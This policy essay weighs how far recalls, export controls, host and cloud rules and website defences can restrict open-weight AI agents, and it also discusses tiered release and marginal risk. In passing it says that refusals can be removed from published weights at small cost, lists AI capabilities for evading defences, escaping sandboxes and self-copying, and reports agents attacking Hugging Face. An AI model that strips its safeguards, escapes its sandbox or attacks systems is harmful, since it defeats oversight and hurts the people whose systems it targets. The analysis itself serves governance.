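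Like Hugging Face's repairs in July, these defences work regardless of who has the weights, because running an agent on private hardware does not give it access to somebody else's server. An attacker can still look for an unfixed flaw, steal another password or spread requests over many addresses. A target therefore needs good defences, which a small organisation may not be able to afford.

A website that blocks all automated visitors also blocks legitimate ones, such as the agents many people now want to shop, book travel or do research for them. If K3 had spread the web searches and page fetches for its chip-industry report over hundreds of sites, each site would have received only a few visits, and its operator could not have told whether the report was about computer chips or about a victim.

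In some cases, no target has a chance to refuse anything until it's too late. A local model can advise a person on making a weapon without contacting any website, which leaves only points of intervention outside computing, such as the suppliers of dangerous materials. An agent that a government runs on its own surveillance records is even harder to restrict from outside, because the government owns the model, the machines and the data.

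### Which measures limit affordances?

A measure can limit an agent's tools and freedoms only if someone other than the user operates something the agent needs while it runs. Changes to the weights do not qualify, because the user runs the model. These changes can make the agent less skilled or make a lost skill harder to restore, but they do not determine which tools the agent gets.

| Measure | What it limits | Effect on someone with the weights and private hardware |
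|---|---|---|
| Removing training data | Capability | Lasts until the user retrains the model or supplies the missing information |
| Tamper-resistant training | How cheaply others can restore a capability | An extra cost, which they pay once |
| Staged release | Affordances, until the weights come out | None after publication |
| Removal from repositories | How easily people get a copy | None if they already have one |
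| Rules at inference hosts | Affordances of the host's customers | None |
| Rules at cloud providers | Affordances of agents on rented machines | None |
| Defences at websites and networks | What any agent can do on those systems | The same as for everyone else |

For the largest models, hosts and cloud providers could restrict most users today, because so few people own enough hardware. Legal duties could make some of these companies act together, which would at least stop customers from moving to a more permissive host. Their influence will shrink as smaller models reach the same level. Defences at the target do not depend on the price of hardware, so they are the only measure in the table that can restrict what a privately run agent can do, but every organisation must set up its own.

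## What does the law require, and who wants such releases restricted?

Several laws and bills let a government order a developer to withdraw an AI model. Such an order works on a hosted model, as the suspension of Fable 5 showed. It is much weaker against an open-weight model because it binds the developer, not the people who hold copies.

### The EU's power to order a recall

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains one of the clearest powers to restrict or recall a model. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this the most extreme step open to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Office can also demand access to a model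 to evaluate it. If the provider offers commitments that would reduce a serious risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act lets providers of most open models skip much of the technical documentation that other providers must give to regulators and customers, if they publish the weights under a free and open licence. This exemption does not cover models with *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers of these models must test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, whether or not the weights are open. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the Chinese models with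 the most training compute took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, which puts them above the threshold. Kimi K2.5, at about 6 × 10²⁴, is below it, though the Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk on other grounds.

It is unclear what "recall" means for a set of weights. The Act defines recall only for an AI *system*, as any measure aiming to return it to the provider, take it out of service or disable its use. If the same meaning applies to models, a provider might comply by making a serious attempt, even if it fails.

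If the Commission ordered Moonshot to recall Kimi K3, Moonshot could close its own service to Europeans, delete its download page and ask inference hosts to drop the model. This would reduce the number of users, since few people own enough hardware to run K3. But a hospital with K3 on its own server would receive no order, and its copy would still work. The order would also reach few of the people who had modified the weights, because Commission guidelines from 2025 suggest treating someone who modifies a model as a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

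### From shutdown duties to transparency

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the following month.

Critics read early drafts of the bill as applying the duty to every copy of a model, which no open-weight developer could have met. The final bill limited the duty to training and to models and derivatives "controlled by a developer". Developers could meet this narrower duty, but publishing a model's weights would put most running copies outside it.

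The bill relied largely on controls over release and hardware, rather than on recalling those published copies. It barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties, including harm from cheaply modified versions. It also required companies that rent out large computing clusters to be able to shut down a customer's machines.

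Newsom objected that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones could be just as dangerous. Later events partly support him. GLM-5.3 is much smaller than K3 but seems better at developing exploits. ChinaTalk also reports that no Chinese model released by 20 October 2026 was thought to have reached 10²⁶ calculations, so SB 1047 would have missed all the leading Chinese open-weight models.

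Later state laws rely on transparency. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models when they deploy them and tell the state about critical safety incidents. It does not require them to be able to shut a model down. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. Reporting duties work better for hosted models than for open-weight ones, because the developer of an open-weight model may not learn of an incident until a victim announces it.

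Congress considered shutdown powers again in 2026. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, members of the House introduced a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would let the government block unsafe models, give AI companies a duty of care and override state AI laws. Blocking an open-weight model before release could work, but trying to shut it down afterwards would mostly fail. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects interest from both parties in the next Congress, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain because different parties will control Congress and the White House.

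### Where export controls can act

An export control requires a company to obtain a licence before it sends certain goods or technology abroad. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that these controls can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints". In June the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could have access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. This stopped people from using the models because they all depended on Anthropic's service. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, three days before the letter arrived, people could already have downloaded them and kept using the models without that service.

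US export rules also generally exclude technology its owner has published for anyone to obtain. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 likewise required licences for the weights of the most powerful closed models but not for published weights. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department formally rescinded the rule on 16 November 2026, having never enforced it.

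A government could act earlier by treating publication itself as an export. In the United States, this would raise a First Amendment question. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the amendment protects source code as speech, but it is unclear whether it also protects weights, which people cannot read as they read code.

Chips are easier to restrict. The rule of 16 November requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre that will give companies based in China, Russia or certain other countries access to more computing power than about 750 H100 processors provide. Running at 40% of their theoretical speed, those processors would need about two years to perform 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, the amount used to train the largest Chinese models. But Moonshot recommends 64 accelerators for running Kimi K3, so the same processors could run eleven copies of it at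 once. The rule can therefore slow the training of new models much more than it can stop people from running published ones. Developers can also partly avoid it, for example by renting from several unconnected data centres or by using chips they already own.

### China's draft controls

China has proposed export controls on weights themselves. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries published a draft list of 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. Exporters would need a licence for a large model's core technology, including its weights, if the model took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance or usage. A model of K3's size would need a licence.

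The draft also covers agents, and the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) lists planning, cooperation between agents, tool use and the ability to operate other systems among the features that bring an agent within the rules. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, reports that the draft would completely prohibit exports of AI with powerful offensive cyber capabilities, such as evading defences, escaping sandboxes and copying itself. The prohibition has technical thresholds, and Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) says it covers technology capable of attacking critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. It is unclear whether a general-purpose model that happens to be good at hacking would count.

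Most open-weight releases would probably continue. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the draft excludes technology already in the public domain and promises streamlined procedures, such as automatic licences, for exports that involve open-source AI. No such procedure exists yet for technology. Colville writes that an automatic licence for imported goods usually takes ten working days, about as long as Moonshot and Z.ai already wait between launching a model on their own services and publishing its weights. He thinks the priority is monitoring, but notes that the ministries could later use the system to delay or block releases.

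The draft takes the opposite approach to hosted access from the American order of June. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that foreigners could keep using even the most advanced Chinese models through websites, apps and paid connections, because the draft restricts transferring the technology, not providing a service. This distinction makes sense for controlling agents, since a company can still cut off a foreign customer of its service.

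The new licence requirements were still proposals when Akin wrote on 20 November, but a duty to register exports of the listed technologies took effect immediately. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration by 22 October. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro, which it built from K3, on 4 November, so the interim rules evidently have not stopped releases of that size. ChinaTalk notes that the exclusion for public technology gives companies a reason to publish new models before the final rules arrive.

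### Does the US review cover open weights?

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asks companies to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before a wider release. Tom's Hardware reports that the scheme is voluntary, creates no licence requirement, and uses a classified benchmark to decide which models it covers. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) warned that developers might learn little about how the government evaluated their models.

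The US frontier model review reportedly exempts open-weight models. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that the White House told American companies at a private meeting on 4 August that Chinese open-weight models were exempt. Hess's *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (2026) says that open-weight models from American companies are exempt too. These reports are hard to check because the government finalised the framework in August but still had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

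Early testing matters most for releases that nobody can reverse, and the exemption leaves those out. Once a foreign model's weights are published, the government can still test it without the developer's consent, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, but by then it is too late to postpone the release.

The practical reasons for the exemption are that a Chinese developer might refuse to submit its model to an American security agency, and that a rule only American developers followed could put them at a disadvantage. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said the administration wanted to support American open-source AI and that a formal regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours.

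### The case for open release

In July 2026, technology companies published a letter defending open weights in response to reports that some US officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models. PPC Land (2026) counted 77 organisations that signed the first version. Microsoft's page hosting the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), listed more than 270 by 3 August, including Nvidia, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

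The letter's signatories concede that a developer loses control of its weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue against prohibition, because attackers use advanced AI and defenders need models of comparable ability to study and answer those attacks. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 this way in July. The signatories add that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that more people can examine a published model for faults.

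Privacy is another reason to publish weights, because a company that runs a model itself does not have to send its customers' records to anyone else. The law firm Mishcon de Reya names sensitive data analysis, regulated work and authorised security testing as legitimate uses of open models. Publishing weights also means that nobody can withdraw a user's copy the way Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June.

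The letter's broadest argument is that if everyone depends on a few closed models, a few companies have the power to set the price and the permitted uses, and a fault at one of them affects a large part of the economy. Open weights already provide an alternative. Uren (2026) reports in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that 60% of American requests through the service OpenRouter in August, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models, and that American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. OpenRouter's customers may not be typical, but its figures also leave out everyone who runs a model privately.

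Many signatories have a financial interest in open weights because they sell chips, rent out computing power or build products on free models. They may still be right about privacy and competition, where users can judge the benefits for themselves. Their case is weaker when they ask for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Waiting for demonstrated harm is reasonable with a hosted model, which the developer can correct after the first serious incident. With published weights, the same incident could show that the release was a mistake, but nobody could reverse it.

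### The case for restriction

Anthropic did not sign. In a post Anthropic published on 27 July, Dario Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He also opposed banning American businesses from using Chinese models, since people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States and use them for military dominance or repression. This danger does not depend on whether the weights are open. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyber or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will behave dangerously. He thinks open weights may carry a higher risk here, because developers can hardly monitor or restrict them and cannot withdraw them.

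Amodei proposes stricter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation and mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The industry proposals he welcomes would exempt less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups.

He disagrees with the letter about defence and thinks it at least as likely that wide access helps attackers more. His example is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years even in the best case. This is a good objection to a general claim that openness favours defenders, but it doesn't refute the claim for cybersecurity, where a defender can sometimes fix a flaw within days.

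Critics suspect a commercial motive. Fortune (2026) reports that the investor David Sacks accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture", or using fear of AI to obtain rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. Anthropic sells closed models, so strict rules on open weights could help its business. But its proposal would also apply to its own models, and people outside closed laboratories share some of the concern. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes a framework from a Chinese standards body that lists the abuse of open-source models as a growing worry.

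A model that passes a mandatory test could become more dangerous later, if somebody writes a better scaffold. Testing also prevents harm only if somebody has the power to stop a model that fails. Amodei's post leaves open who would have that power and how bad a result would have to be for them to use it.

### Tiered and delayed release

Proposals for tiered release seek a middle ground between publishing everything and publishing nothing. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) accepts that most models can be open but argues that the risks of publishing some very capable ones may outweigh the benefits. For those, it suggests alternatives such as gradual release and supervised access for researchers and auditors.

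A simple rule would let anyone publish models below a capability threshold, require tests and a waiting period for models above it, and make the most dangerous models available only through a hosted service. Researchers and defenders could apply for access during the waiting period. OpenAI did something similar in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. It published the smallest version in February and increasingly large ones over the following nine months, while it watched for misuse.

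A waiting period gives defenders more time only if most leading developers observe it. If Moonshot alone had held back K3.1 Pro for six months, Amazon would still have published its open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December. If the wait had applied only to American developers, K3.1 Pro would have come out on schedule, and the best open-weight model would have been just as capable as without the wait.

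The strictest tier also depends on whom the developer trusts. Vetted access would suit a security company with a legal department, but a volunteer who maintains open-source software might not qualify. Vetted access would also not satisfy users who want independence, because whoever grants access can withdraw it.

### What about developers in other countries?

Most of the leading open-weight models come from China, so any restriction has to be judged partly by its effect there.

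| Measure | Effect on developers abroad |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Applies to anyone who offers a model in the EU, but is hard to enforce against a company with no business there |
| US voluntary review | None on open-weight developers, whom it reportedly exempts |
| US chip controls | Make new models slower and more expensive to train; no effect on published weights |
| China's draft controls | Reach the leading Chinese developers, but not American or European ones |
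| Mandatory testing, as Amodei proposes | Full effect only if other governments, including China's, take part |
| Delayed release | None unless their own governments adopt it or they choose to wait |
| Leaving open weights unrestricted, as the July letter asks | None; relies on competition and better defences |

Amodei admits that testing would have to be global. He thinks China might cooperate at least on biological weapons, because an engineered pandemic would threaten it too. The Chinese draft makes such cooperation slightly more plausible, since it cites attacks by non-state actors on critical infrastructure as a reason for control. But the draft also protects Chinese intellectual property, and a government may license a model for commercial reasons over its safety officials' objections.

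American policy has focused on dependence on China, which is a different problem from irreversibility. The congressional report that Uren discusses recommends building up American open-weight models as an alternative to Chinese ones. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* describes a plan to make companies publicly disclose their use of Chinese models. Either measure might move customers to American models, but nobody could recall an American open-weight agent after its release.

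### Marginal risk

Opponents of restriction often ask about a release's *marginal risk*, the harm it adds beyond what people can already do. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out a way to assess it. An analyst identifies a threat, considers how serious it already is and how well existing defences work, looks for evidence that open models make it worse, and asks how hard the new risk would be to defend against. Kapoor and colleagues found that research on many of the feared misuses had not done this.

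Asking the question prevents pointless restrictions. If a chatbot gives instructions that anyone can find in a library, withholding its weights protects nobody. Blocking an open-weight agent achieves little if an equally capable one is already available for the same price.

Agents make the comparison harder. An equally capable closed model is the wrong baseline, because its developer can ban a user or withdraw the model. Price also matters, because an attacker can make more attempts with a cheaper model of the same ability. An assessment that compares models only on short tasks could miss most of the added danger, because a small gain on short tasks can become a large one on long tasks.

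A series of releases creates a further problem. Let *C*₀ be the capability that people can already download and *C*ₖ the capability available after the *k*th release. Each release adds *C*ₖ − *C*ₖ₋₁, and all *n* releases together add

(*C*₁ − *C*₀) + (*C*₂ − *C*₁) + … + (*C*ₙ − *C*ₙ₋₁) = *C*ₙ − *C*₀.

If a rule allows every release that adds less than some fixed amount, the total can still grow without limit, because each release raises the baseline for the next.

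Moonshot's hacking test shows how this could happen. The released K3.1 Pro scored slightly below DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, so by this measure it did not surpass the most capable open-weight model. Moonshot had aimed for this, in effect applying a marginal-risk standard. Yet V4.1-Flash scored 52 points higher than K3, whose weights had come out just over three months before those of K3.1 Pro. If a rule had allowed each release to raise the top score by only five points, eleven releases could have produced the same rise without any developer breaking the rule.

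Even when its measured marginal risk is zero, each further release of an open-weight model with the same dangerous capability also makes it harder for inference hosts to agree to restrict access. If only one model has the capability, the hosts could agree to drop it, and a customer without the hardware to run it would have to find another way to use it or a substitute. If five models have it, the hosts would have to agree to drop all five.

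A regulator could respond by comparing every release with the models available on a fixed date, or by setting an absolute limit on capability, so that small steps count towards a total. But if four developers had already published models over the limit, stopping the fifth would deprive its users of the benefits and do little for anyone's safety. An absolute limit therefore has to bind the first developer that would cross it, whatever country it works in. Marginal risk remains the better guide to whether a particular later release is worth blocking.
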